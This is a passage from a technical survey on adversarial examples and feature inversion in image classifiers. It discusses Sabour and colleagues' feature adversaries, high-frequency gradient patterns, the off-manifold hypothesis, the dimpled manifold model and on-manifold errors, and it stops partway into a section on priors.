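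In a direction with high sensitivity s, gradient descent can correct an error with a smaller movement and in fewer steps. Removing an error of size e from the representation requires moving the image by only e/s. If J stays constant and the step size is η, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηs², so with small steps an error in a direction with ten times the sensitivity shrinks about a hundred times as fast. In directions with zero sensitivity, the image doesn't move at all. Descent therefore makes most of its changes where a tiny movement has a large effect on the representation, whether or not natural images ever vary in that way.

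Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, measured these sensitivities in a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It is the image encoder of CLIP, a model that gives pictures and their captions similar representations. The encoder turns 150,528 colour values into 1,024 numbers, so around any image at least 149,504 perpendicular directions leave the representation unchanged to a first approximation. The directions chosen by gradient descent were about 100 times as sensitive as random directions and about 10,000 times as sensitive as directions that leave the representation nearly unchanged.

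The number of dimensions explains part of the factor of 100. Only about √(1,024/150,528), or 8%, of a random direction's length falls outside the unchanging set, which alone would make that direction about 12 times less sensitive than a typical direction outside the set. The remaining factor of about 8 comes from a few dominant directions, which Salman and colleagues also found in the singular values.

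Their searches matched the target representation while changing the pixels so little that the researchers multiplied the differences by 50 to make them visible. With these new representations, the model classified photographs of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) used the same procedure to match photographs to the representations of chosen texts instead of images. It could make several versions of one photograph that look the same but match different texts.

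Inversion without a prior can avoid this result if a larger representation rules out the unwanted preimages. Suppose the toy representation has a second output equal to x₁, and the target is (1, 1). Now (1, 0) is the only preimage, and gradient descent will eventually find it. With a step size of 1/101, however, the first step from (0, 0) leads to about (0.02, 0.099), almost the same place as before. Closing 99% of the remaining gap then takes about 470 more steps, so a search that stops early may still return something close to one of the excluded preimages.

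Early layers of image classifiers are large in this sense. The first layer of the 19-layer classifier VGG19 produces about 3.2 million numbers from 150,528 colour values. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) inverted this network's representations of 64 photographs and recovered the originals accurately from its lower and middle layers. They usually generated the image with an untrained network that suppresses fine noise, but they report that their findings held when they adjusted random pixels directly instead.

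Onoo and colleagues then added random noise to the representation before inverting it. They measured the noise by correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation between the original and altered representations. In tests with the noise-suppressing generator, inversion from the first layer still recovered the photograph at an average distance of up to 0.81. This limit fell to 0.73 at the start of the third block of layers, 0.40 at the start of the fourth and 0.11 at the start of the fifth. Adversarial results are therefore mainly a problem for inversion from deeper layers, which people also find hardest to interpret by other means.

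### Feature adversaries in CaffeNet

Sabour and colleagues studied such inputs in the most detail, mainly on CaffeNet, a network very similar to AlexNet. They solved the constrained problem with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable between two bounds. The usual limit of 10 colour steps worked for most images, networks and layers, but layers near the input needed a larger limit.

In the test on 100 random pairs, the images were altered to match the guide at layer FC7, which has 4,096 numbers. Of the altered images, 95% got the guide's label and none kept the source's. Among images made for other networks, including two that other researchers had trained on pictures of places, between 97% and 100% got the guide's label. Networks misclassified images made for a different network 54% of the time on average, but usually not with the guide's label, so the match with the guide depends largely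 on the particular network.

A label captures little of a 4,096-number representation, so the researchers also measured how close the representations were. They divided the altered image's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide. A ratio of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no progress. In a test at FC7 on more than 20,000 pairs, with changes limited to 5 colour steps, the ratio fell below 0.8 in 99.9% of cases. With a limit of 10, only 8% of the altered images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average. Many altered images were closer to the guide than any real image was.

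Nearest neighbours give a comparison that doesn't depend on units of distance. For 100 pairs, Sabour and colleagues found the three real images closest to the altered image and the three closest to the guide, leaving out the guide itself. On CaffeNet, the two sets were identical in 71% of cases and shared at least two images in 95%. On the five other networks, they were identical in 72% to 91% of cases.

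To see where in the network the change happens, the researchers inverted the altered images' representations at three layers, using Mahendran and Vedaldi's method with its penalty on unnatural images. Inversions from the lowest of the three looked more like the source, while those from higher layers resembled the guide. The representation generally began to resemble the guide's at the layer the attack targeted. When the attack targeted the third convolutional layer, the inversion from that layer showed a mixture of source and guide.

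The active units followed the same pattern. In the first convolutional layer, the altered image and its source shared 78% of the units active for either image. The overlap fell to 33% in the fifth convolutional layer and 12% at FC7. For adversarial examples that aimed only at a wrong label, the overlap in these layers was 94%, 70% and 39%. In the upper layers, a feature adversary therefore activates a largely different set of units from its source, more so than an ordinary attack does.

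### Inliers among natural representations

A representation can be close to the guide's and still be unusual in a way that no natural image's representation is. Sabour and colleagues tested for this with two measures. For each guide, they found the 20 real images with the nearest representations and randomly chose 15 as a reference set. They then compared the altered image with the other five and with the 41st to 50th nearest images.

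The first measure assumes that natural representations near the guide lie close to a flat plane. The researchers used probabilistic principal component analysis to fit a Gaussian distribution of this shape to the reference set, and centred it on the guide. They then calculated how likely the altered image's representation was under this distribution, relative to the guide's.

The second measure makes no assumption about a plane. For a point z, a guide g and k reference points rᵢ, all of them representations, it is

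Ω(z, g) = (1/k) Σ cos(angle between rᵢ − z and rᵢ − g)

If z lies among the reference points as the guide does, the directions from z to those points are similar to the directions from the guide, and Ω is close to its maximum of 1. The reference points all lie in roughly the same direction from a point far outside the group, so Ω is lower there.

By both measures, the representations of the altered images at FC7 and at the last pooling layer were inliers, typical of natural representations near the guide. Ordinary adversarial examples did not fit a Gaussian of this kind around their own nearest neighbour.

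The result is less surprising given that both measures are centred on the guide and the attack brings the representation very close to it. It still matters for inversion, because if the altered image's representation looks natural even by these measures, checking how well an inversion matches its target cannot reveal that the image is adversarial. The measures apply only to representations, so they do not show whether the altered images themselves lie off the data manifold.

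### Untrained networks and linearity

Feature adversaries don't require a trained network. Sabour and colleagues replaced CaffeNet's weights with random ones and repeated the attack. In one version they also made the random weights orthonormal, which stops a layer from stretching some directions much more than others. The average distance ratios were:

| Target layer | Weights | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 25 |
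|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Second convolution | random, orthonormal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Second convolution | random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| FC7 | trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

At FC7, the trained network was hardly easier to attack than the one with orthonormal weights. The researchers concluded that the network's architecture may be a significant cause of this vulnerability. An inversion can therefore match its target closely without depending on anything the network learned.

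To make the attack work on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the limit until traces of the guide became visible. The attack also often failed at FC7 on a version of CaffeNet trained further to recognise photographic styles, though it worked at that network's final layer. They suggested that the extra training had distorted FC7, so distance there was no longer a useful measure of similarity.

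They also tested whether linearity could explain their results. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, solved the same problem, and passed the resulting images through the real network. These images never got closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance, while the full search reached 50% or less at layers as low as the second convolution. The two-variable example is exactly linear, so it describes what each step of a real search favours but not the whole path, because the Jacobian changes along the way and the search must recompute it. In the examples Salman and colleagues plotted, the representation changed roughly linearly between an image and its altered version, so the curvature seems to matter less in some networks than in others.

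### The origin of high-frequency patterns

Unconstrained activation maximisation has the same problem. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started from random noise and adjusted the image to activate chosen units of GoogLeNet. The images filled with fine, meaningless patterns that strongly activated the units. After long optimisation, some of what the unit detects in real pictures also tended to appear, but the fine patterns dominated, and carefully tuning the step size did not remove them. Olah and colleagues consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples.

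Such patterns have a high spatial frequency, meaning that their colours alternate over a few pixels, as on a fine checkerboard. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so most of the variation is at low frequencies. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) attributes the noise to this mismatch between natural images and the patterns networks are sensitive to. Fine patterns correspond to x₂ in the two-variable example, a direction in which the data vary little but which has a strong effect.

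Olah and colleagues suspected that much of this sensitivity comes from strided convolutions and pooling, but they did not claim to understand it fully. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the *kernel*, over its input. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, which makes the output smaller. AlexNet's first convolution has a stride of 4, and after its last pooling layer, neighbouring entries of the representation are 32 pixels apart in the image.

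*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) applies, in an example, a two-by-two kernel with three weights of 1 and one of −1 to a 16-by-16 input of ones. The stride is 2, so the kernel's positions don't overlap and each pixel is multiplied by only one weight. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 for one pixel in every two-by-two block and 1 for the other three. This repeating pattern comes from the kernel and the stride, and would be the same for any image.

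Overlap can cause a similar pattern even if all the weights are equal. A kernel three pixels wide with a stride of 2 alternately covers pixels along a row once and twice, so in two dimensions some pixels contribute to one output and others to two or four. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the checkerboards in pictures made by neural networks to this uneven overlap in deconvolution. Backpropagation through a convolution performs the same operation, so the pattern appears in gradients too. In AlexNet's first layer, where the kernel is 11 pixels wide and the stride is 4, each pixel that isn't near an edge is covered by four to nine kernel positions.

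The extreme case is a single-pixel kernel with a stride of 2, which some layers of ResNet-50 use. It skips three quarters of its input. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that only the remaining quarter receives any gradient through it, which adds noise to images inverted by gradient descent. Max pooling has a comparable effect because it keeps only the largest value in each small window and passes the gradient only to that value's position.

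*Saliency strikes back* (2023) tested the role of pooling by comparing ResNet-50 with max pooling to a version with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the window. The gradients had more high-frequency content with max pooling, as Olah and colleagues' explanation predicts. But some high-frequency content remained with average pooling, so max pooling is only part of the cause.

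The gradient is the exact rate of change of the activation, so these patterns are not errors. If the gradient contains a checkerboard, adding a faint checkerboard to the image raises the activation. Strides and pooling make a network sensitive to fine patterns that photographs rarely contain, and repeated steps build those patterns up in the image. This explanation fits the finding that random weights are enough for feature adversaries. But CLIP's vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches once and has no pooling between its later layers, is still easy to attack. Downsampling can therefore explain the texture of the noise better than it can explain adversarial inputs in general.

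The problem persists in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies activation maximisation to diffusion models. These models generate pictures by removing noise step by step from compressed codes, which a decoder then turns into pictures. The search is over these codes, partly because the decoder's own convolutions would add more checkerboards to the gradient. But an unrestricted search can move to codes outside the range that the decoder usually received in training, and these produce overexposed pictures with garish colours.

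### Noise-like images and near-copies

Unconstrained searches return two kinds of misleading image, depending largely on where they start. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) illustrates both for activation maximisation. A search from random noise produced an image that CaffeNet labelled "bell pepper", though a person sees only noise. Nguyen and colleagues call such images rubbish examples or fooling images. A search from a real photograph can easily end at a near-copy that the network labels differently, such as a school bus labelled "ostrich".

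Only the near-copy is strictly an adversarial example, because people still recognise the original image in it, whereas a fooling image has no such original. Researchers often call both "adversarial" because the network's response to each disagrees with what a person sees.

Fooling images don't depend on irregular gradients. Sabour and colleagues describe earlier work that used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient, to produce patterns that networks classified as common objects, often with 99% confidence. These patterns were very unlike photographs, so Sabour and colleagues were not surprised that a network trained only on photographs handled them badly.

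The two kinds of image also reveal different properties of a network. A near-copy exists because the network is too sensitive to changes in some directions, so an invisible change has a large effect. A noise-like inversion can arise because the network isn't sensitive enough in other directions, so the search leaves the image unchanged there and the starting noise remains. This is why so much of the arbitrary starting value of 3 survived in the toy example's endpoint, (3.18, −0.22).

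*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* provides evidence that these properties can vary separately. A model metamer is an input whose activations at one stage of a network match those of a natural picture or sound. People often could not recognise metamers made from late stages of leading vision and hearing models. A model's vulnerability to adversarial examples did not fully predict how recognisable its metamers were. Other models also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people could not, which suggests that each model ignores some differences that its task doesn't require it to ignore.

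## Do adversarial examples lie off the data manifold?

In the two-variable example, all natural data had x₂ = 0, and every search ended at a point with x₂ ≠ 0. According to the *off-manifold hypothesis*, small adversarial perturbations work in a similar way in real networks, by pushing images off the data manifold, where training did little to shape the network's behaviour.

To make this precise, let M be the manifold and x an image on it. Near x, a curved surface is almost flat, so one can split any small perturbation into two perpendicular parts,

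δ = δ_on + δ_off

where δ_on runs along the surface and δ_off points away from it. The hypothesis makes a claim about location, that δ_off accounts for nearly all of δ, so the altered image lies at a clear distance from M. It also makes a claim about cause, that δ_off is what changes the network's output and that an equally small step along M would rarely do so.

Almost any perturbation moves an image off the data manifold M. If M has k dimensions and the input space has n, a random perturbation typically has only √(k/n) of its length along M. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the photographs of a single ImageNet category fill roughly 20 of 150,528 dimensions, which would put about 1% of a random perturbation's length along the manifold. Random noise therefore also leaves the manifold at nearly a right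 angle, yet it seldom changes the label. A measured distance from the manifold means little without a comparison to random noise.

The larger obstacle is that nobody has the true manifold of natural images. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that lenses distort pictures in different ways and that compression leaves artefacts, so it is debatable whether a given altered photograph still counts as natural. Researchers use three substitutes:

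- synthetic data, whose manifold is known exactly because a formula generates it, but which may not resemble photographs;
- a generative model trained on real images, which may produce some images that are off the true manifold and miss others that are on it;
- a flat approximation around each image, built from its nearest neighbours or from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it.

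### Why training leaves room off the manifold

The geometric argument starts from the fact that training measures the loss only on data. Suppose that it has brought the loss close to zero everywhere on M near x. The loss then stays constant as one moves along M, so for every direction t along the surface

∇ₓL · t = 0

The gradient must therefore be perpendicular to M, so an attack that follows it begins by leaving the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) gives this argument, which assumes a nearly perfect classifier. The argument also doesn't establish how large the gradient is, and a small one would do no harm.

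For one simple kind of network there is a proof that it is large. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with a single hidden layer,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(wᵢ · x, 0)

in which training changes only the first-layer weights wᵢ. When the training program processes an example x, it changes each wᵢ by some multiple of x. If all the data lie in a flat subspace, no multiple of x has any component perpendicular to that subspace. That component of each weight vector therefore keeps its random starting value to the end of training. As in the two-variable example, the data place no constraint on the network's response to the unused directions.

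Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of unused dimensions, and a the number of the m hidden units that are active for x. With high probability, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data then has a length of at least

√( aℓ / 2md )

If half the units are active and 90% of the dimensions are unused, this comes to 0.47, whatever the number of inputs. An image with values of about 1 has a length of about √d, or 55 for a small CIFAR-10 picture, so a step that is short by comparison can change the score considerably. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small perpendicular step flips the label, and that the same direction works for many inputs. This second theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), a severe restriction that allows at most eight hidden units for CIFAR-10 images and about 200 for ImageNet images. In this setting, smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights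 make the network more robust in the unused directions, and experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggest that this may extend to deeper networks.

Real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, although in CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. A 2020 theorem, restated in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), shows that even when the manifold M is curved, one can add to a network a function that is zero everywhere on M but has almost any chosen gradient perpendicular to M. The freedom in the two-variable example therefore exists on curved manifolds, but that doesn't make off-manifold gradients arbitrary in practice. The 2026 paper found the perpendicular part "highly informative" in trained networks, and it lists limited capacity and the biases of the training method among the constraints.

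Off-manifold directions may be necessary for the task. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers classes that overlap along the manifold and differ only in the remaining directions. The best classifier must use those directions, but training converges slowly in them and stops with a decision boundary too close to the data. On this account, a network is vulnerable because it has only partly learned to use these directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are meaningless. Whether adversarial perturbations exploit predictive patterns (called non-robust features) is a separate question from where the altered images lie.

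Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of the input space a network assigns to a class. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. They then calculated the *participation ratio* of the resulting images,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in a single direction and n if they vary equally in all n. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class fills nearly the whole space, so any image is close to every class.

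The figure of 3,060 needs careful interpretation because the images would have had a high participation ratio simply from how the searches ran. They began at random noise, which varies almost equally in all directions, and in non-robust networks they ended very near their starting points. The experiment does show that a region of high confidence lies close to almost any noise image, and the researchers report that distance from noise is a reliable proxy for distance from natural images.

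### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation for the off-manifold gradients in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In a three-dimensional analogy, all natural images lie on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it. Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces a nearly horizontal decision boundary close to the sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than the vertical walls one might expect. The classifier labels everything above the boundary as cat and everything below it as guacamole, although almost nothing in either half of the room looks like a cat or guacamole.

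In the model, training reaches this state in two phases. In the quick "clinging" phase, the boundary starts in a random position and moves towards the sheet, because it must move that way to get past the misclassified examples. In the slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary develops shallow dents that put each example on its correct side. Shallow dents are easier to make than deep ones, and they are enough if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction.

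The model explains several puzzling facts. Adversarial perturbations are small because the boundary is just above or below each image. They don't resemble the target class because they point up or down, while images of the target class lie far away along the sheet. Shamir and colleagues consider the main open problem to be why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The evidence is clearest in low dimensions. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on points along a line in a square and on points in a plane in a cube. In both cases, plots show the decision boundary moving close to the data within a few training passes and then bending around the labels. For CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. It fell quickly at first and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But the distance would also fall if the network's gradients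 grew in every direction early in training, and it was already small at the start.

For real images, Shamir and colleagues trained autoencoders and used them to estimate a flat piece of manifold at each image. They made adversarial examples under the l2 norm, split each perturbation into δ_on and δ_off, and also ran attacks that could move only along the estimated manifold or only perpendicular to it:

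| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of δ divided by length of δ_on | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for random perturbations | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Share of the change in score due to δ_on | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Distance needed off the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

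On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an attack that stayed on the estimated manifold had to move about four to six times as far as an unrestricted attack, while an attack that couldn't move along the manifold needed almost no extra distance. These results support the claim about cause less strongly than they appear to, because the rows of the table aren't independent. Over such short distances a network is roughly linear, and an l2 attack moves roughly along the gradient. If R is the ratio in the first row, the share of the effect due to δ_on should then be about 1/R², or 7%, 3% and 3%, and the distance needed on the manifold should be about R times the unrestricted distance. Both predictions are close to the measurements.

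The table's one finding is therefore the value of R, which exceeds the random baseline only for CIFAR-10. On the other two data sets, the perturbations lay closer to the manifold than random ones would. Off-manifold directions accounted for most of the adversarial effect in these networks, but largely because there are so many of them. The figures don't show that training turned the gradient away from the manifold, which the dimpled manifold model requires.

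The approximation is also coarse. On average, the rebuilt images were 2.1, 7.9 and 38.8 away from the originals on the three data sets, while the adversarial perturbations had lengths of about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. For ImageNet, the researchers therefore estimated the manifold's direction at a point about 260 times as far from the original as the adversarial example was. Still, the on-manifold perturbations of digits and small photographs made visual sense. One opened the loops of an 8 to make it look more like a 2, and another coloured a plane like a bird. Such changes would be unlikely if the estimated directions were entirely wrong.

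In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 images and found the shortest step from each to the decision boundary, then the shortest step perpendicular to all earlier ones, until they had 50. For an ordinarily trained network, even the fiftieth step was too small to notice. The boundary also stayed close in most directions between these steps, which contradicts the early idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. With ten classes, an image has only nine boundaries with other classes, and if these were perfectly flat, they could supply at most nine such perpendicular steps. So the boundary must bend around the image much more than a sheet with shallow dents would. Paiton and colleagues did not test whether the 50 directions leave the data manifold.

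### Tests with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues avoided the approximation problem with a synthetic data set, FONTS. A program takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts and shifts, shears, scales and rotates it to make a 28-by-28-pixel image. Every image on the manifold corresponds to a letter, a font and six transformation values, so a search over those six values can find the image on the manifold closest to an adversarial one. The researchers attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3.

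The closest image was almost always the original test image. The adversarial image's distance from the manifold was therefore almost equal to the perturbation's length, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Handwritten digits from the EMNIST collection gave the same result, with the 50 nearest neighbours of each image used to approximate the manifold. But with six free values and 784 pixels, a random perturbation would also have ended more than 99% of its own length from the manifold. The test therefore confirms that the adversarial examples lie off the manifold but provides little evidence about why they do.

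Kindermans and Staats designed a better test of cause. In their *Squiggles* data set, each 60-by-60-pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes 100 points along the curve from a list of random numbers, the *latent code*, then draws the curve and checks for a crossing, so it can recompute the correct label after any change to the code. A person can also judge the images by eye. The researchers trained a ResNet-34 on more than 66 million of these images, never repeating one, and it reached 98.75% test accuracy.

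They then attacked it in two ways. The first was a PGD attack on the pixels with an l2 limit of 0.15, which made changes that were very hard to see and reduced the accuracy to 12.86%. The second was an attack on the latent code, which can reach only images that the program could have drawn. They tried nine limits, from barely visible changes to large ones, and the most effective reduced the accuracy only to 94.8%. Raising the limit didn't make the attack more effective, partly because a large change often made the curve easier to classify.

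This result answers the objection about the random baseline. If on-manifold attacks failed only because the manifold offers fewer directions, letting them move farther would have compensated, as it did in the tests by Shamir and colleagues, but here it didn't. The few on-manifold errors also tended to be on hard cases. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each latent code was from one with the opposite correct label. Only 6% of ordinary test images were within the smallest distance they measured, compared with 53% of those the network misclassified without any attack. On-manifold adversarial errors fell between the two groups, which is why the researchers call them "excusable". The pixel attack succeeded on easy and hard curves alike.

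The researchers also added random noise to every pixel during training, in effect thickening the manifold until it covered the adversarial images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy digits gave almost no protection, but their noise was only as strong as the attack, while the noise added to the curves had a typical length of 4.8, or 32 times the attack's limit. The improvement is weaker evidence than the latent attack, because anything that makes a network less sensitive around its training images should help, whatever causes the vulnerability.

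Noise training also becomes harder to apply as images grow. It gave 88.52% accuracy on curves of 120 by 120 pixels, with an attack limit of 0.30 to keep the change per pixel the same. An earlier study had found such training much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats attribute part of the difference to smaller data sets and ambiguous labels.

If the hypothesis is right, mapping an input back onto the manifold before classifying it should be a good defence. Several defences used this approach with learned generative models, and attackers defeated them. Kindermans and Staats attribute those failures to the difficulty of learning the manifold accurately rather than to a mistake in the hypothesis. Their results make this explanation plausible, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute with real photographs.

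### Errors on the manifold

The strictest form of the hypothesis allows no adversarial examples on the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) disproved it in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a data set now usually called the adversarial spheres. The data are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. After 50 million training examples, a network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million new points.

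The researchers then ran PGD but put the point back on its own sphere after every step, which keeps it on the manifold and preserves its correct label. The attack still found errors, and the nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

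Mistakes can be this rare and yet this close because of the shape of a high-dimensional sphere. Any single coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 is typically only about 1/√n in size, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the sphere's surface is thus close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. Suppose that a model gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to begin only 2.33/√500, or about 0.10, above the equator, so most points are close to it. For an error rate μ, the largest possible average distance is approximately

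Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23, not far above the measured 0.18. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and their distances were all close to this limit. On this data set, a model can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

These spheres are unusual manifolds, however. Each has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off it, whereas photographs appear to occupy a tiny fraction of the dimensions of pixel space. The result refutes the claim that adversarial examples exist only off the manifold, but it doesn't show what happens when nearly all directions lead off it.

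Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that the explanation doesn't carry over fully to handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, five times closer than its error rate required. They also considered a flat boundary across a direction in which digits barely vary. It cut off 0.01% of the digits and was an average distance of 0.084 from them. Such a boundary barely lowers a network's test accuracy but makes it extremely vulnerable, much as the off-manifold hypothesis would predict. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found evidence that the number of input dimensions does affect vulnerability, but also that key assumptions of the existing geometric explanations fail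 in practice.

On-manifold adversarial examples exist for more realistic data too. Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model for each class of digits, clothing and faces, and searched its latent codes for images that the classifier got wrong. The successful changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the ordinary test error, while that of pixel attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data, found by a search. The relationship was clearest for letters and digits. For faces, most of the generated images were unrealistic because the generative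 models were too poor.

Diffusion models produce far more convincing pictures and allow the same kind of search. An attacker can use the classifier's gradient to steer each denoising step, or adjust the compressed code from which the picture is made, until the classifier gives a wrong answer. The result can pass for a normal photograph. The off-manifold hypothesis, however, concerns images very close to a photograph that the classifier gets right. These attacks usually drop the tight limit on pixel changes, and those that generate a picture from scratch have no original to stay close to. Without that limit, a successful attack doesn't contradict the hypothesis. It shows that the classifier gets some natural-looking pictures wrong, as any test error already does.

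Looking natural doesn't prove that an image is on the manifold either. The altered panda that GoogLeNet labelled "gibbon" also looks like a normal photograph, and an image generated using a classifier's gradient may contain similar faint patterns. To contradict the hypothesis for small perturbations, an attack would have to change the image only slightly, preserve its true label and add nothing that a camera could not have recorded. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a learned generator only approximates what cameras record.

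### Off-manifold and improbable images

An image can be improbable without being off the manifold, because "off-manifold" describes where an image lies, not how often such images occur. For example, a letter in an obscure font, rotated as far as the FONTS program allows, is unlikely but lies exactly on the manifold. If the manifold is perfectly thin, an image just off it has zero probability, however close it is. Stutz and colleagues claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, which is a stronger claim than the earlier finding that they have low probability. They point out that some background pixels in EMNIST never vary, so changing one produces an image that the data set could not contain.

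Photographs are different, because sensor noise and compression slightly alter every pixel. This gives their distribution some thickness, so a photograph with a faint adversarial pattern is not strictly impossible. But probability doesn't separate harmful patterns from harmless ones. The noise that Kindermans and Staats added to their curves has the same strength in every direction, so an adversarial perturbation and a random one of equal length are equally likely under it. The adversarial one was much more effective, even against the network trained with that noise.

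For small perturbations and ordinarily trained networks, the evidence favours a moderate version of the hypothesis. The experiment with curves provides good evidence that leaving the manifold can be the main cause of adversarial errors, at least when training data are plentiful and labels are exact. The adversarial spheres show that it is not the only possible cause. For photographs, the support comes from rough approximations, and most of it would also be expected simply because there are so many off-manifold directions. A more cautious claim is that small adversarial perturbations act mainly through directions in which natural images vary little. This can be tested by measuring how real images vary, without deciding exactly where the manifold ends.

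## Why are adversarial inputs excluded, and what does "faithful" mean?

In the two-variable example, an unrestricted search found an input that matched the target of 1 exactly but looked like a 0. Researchers who invert real networks usually try to keep such inputs out of their results. The argument for excluding them has three premises:

1. Inversion should show what a representation retains about the kind of data that the network handles.
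2. Training determines the network's behaviour on those data but leaves it largely unspecified elsewhere.
3. An adversarial preimage matches the target only through this unspecified behaviour.

If all three are true, an adversarial preimage misleads anyone who uses it to judge what the representation retained. On natural data the toy representation equals x₁, so it retains x₁ perfectly, but the preimage (0.0099, 0.099) makes it seem unable to distinguish 0 from 1. Similarly, if inverting the representation of a dog photograph returns what looks like a cat, one might conclude that the network confuses dogs with cats, even if it never confuses real photographs of them.

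### How the argument arose

Researchers were inverting neural networks long before anyone made this argument. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) notes that gradient-based inversion of early networks often produced noisy or adversarial-like images. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that those early methods did not use natural-image priors.

In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi reconciled two groups of findings that seemed inconsistent. Several researchers had rebuilt recognisable pictures from SIFT and HOG, older hand-designed representations that summarise the directions of edges in an image, so these must retain much of the image. But others had used adversarial noise to make any two images nearly identical in SIFT, and Szegedy and colleagues had changed a network's labels with noise too faint to see. Mahendran and Vedaldi considered the inconsistency "easily resolved", because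 the noise has a high-frequency structure that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A representation can therefore preserve the differences between natural images and still confuse artificial ones.

The 2016 version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's follow-up paper is more cautious. It says the inconsistency "may be resolved" in this way, and suggests that more regular representations could avoid the problem.

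Olah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Feature Visualization*. They found the adversarial results of unrestricted searches interesting, but wanted to understand "how these models work in real life". They also warned against restricting the search too much. One reason to generate an image, rather than pick one from a collection, is to separate what makes a unit respond from what merely tends to appear alongside it. A search confined to very realistic images is less able to do this, because every natural image that contains the cause may also contain something else.

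### Prior and match

The argument becomes more precise in terms of probability. The *posterior* probability of an input x is its probability once one knows the target representation Φ₀:

p(x | Φ₀) ∝ p(x) · p(Φ₀ | x)

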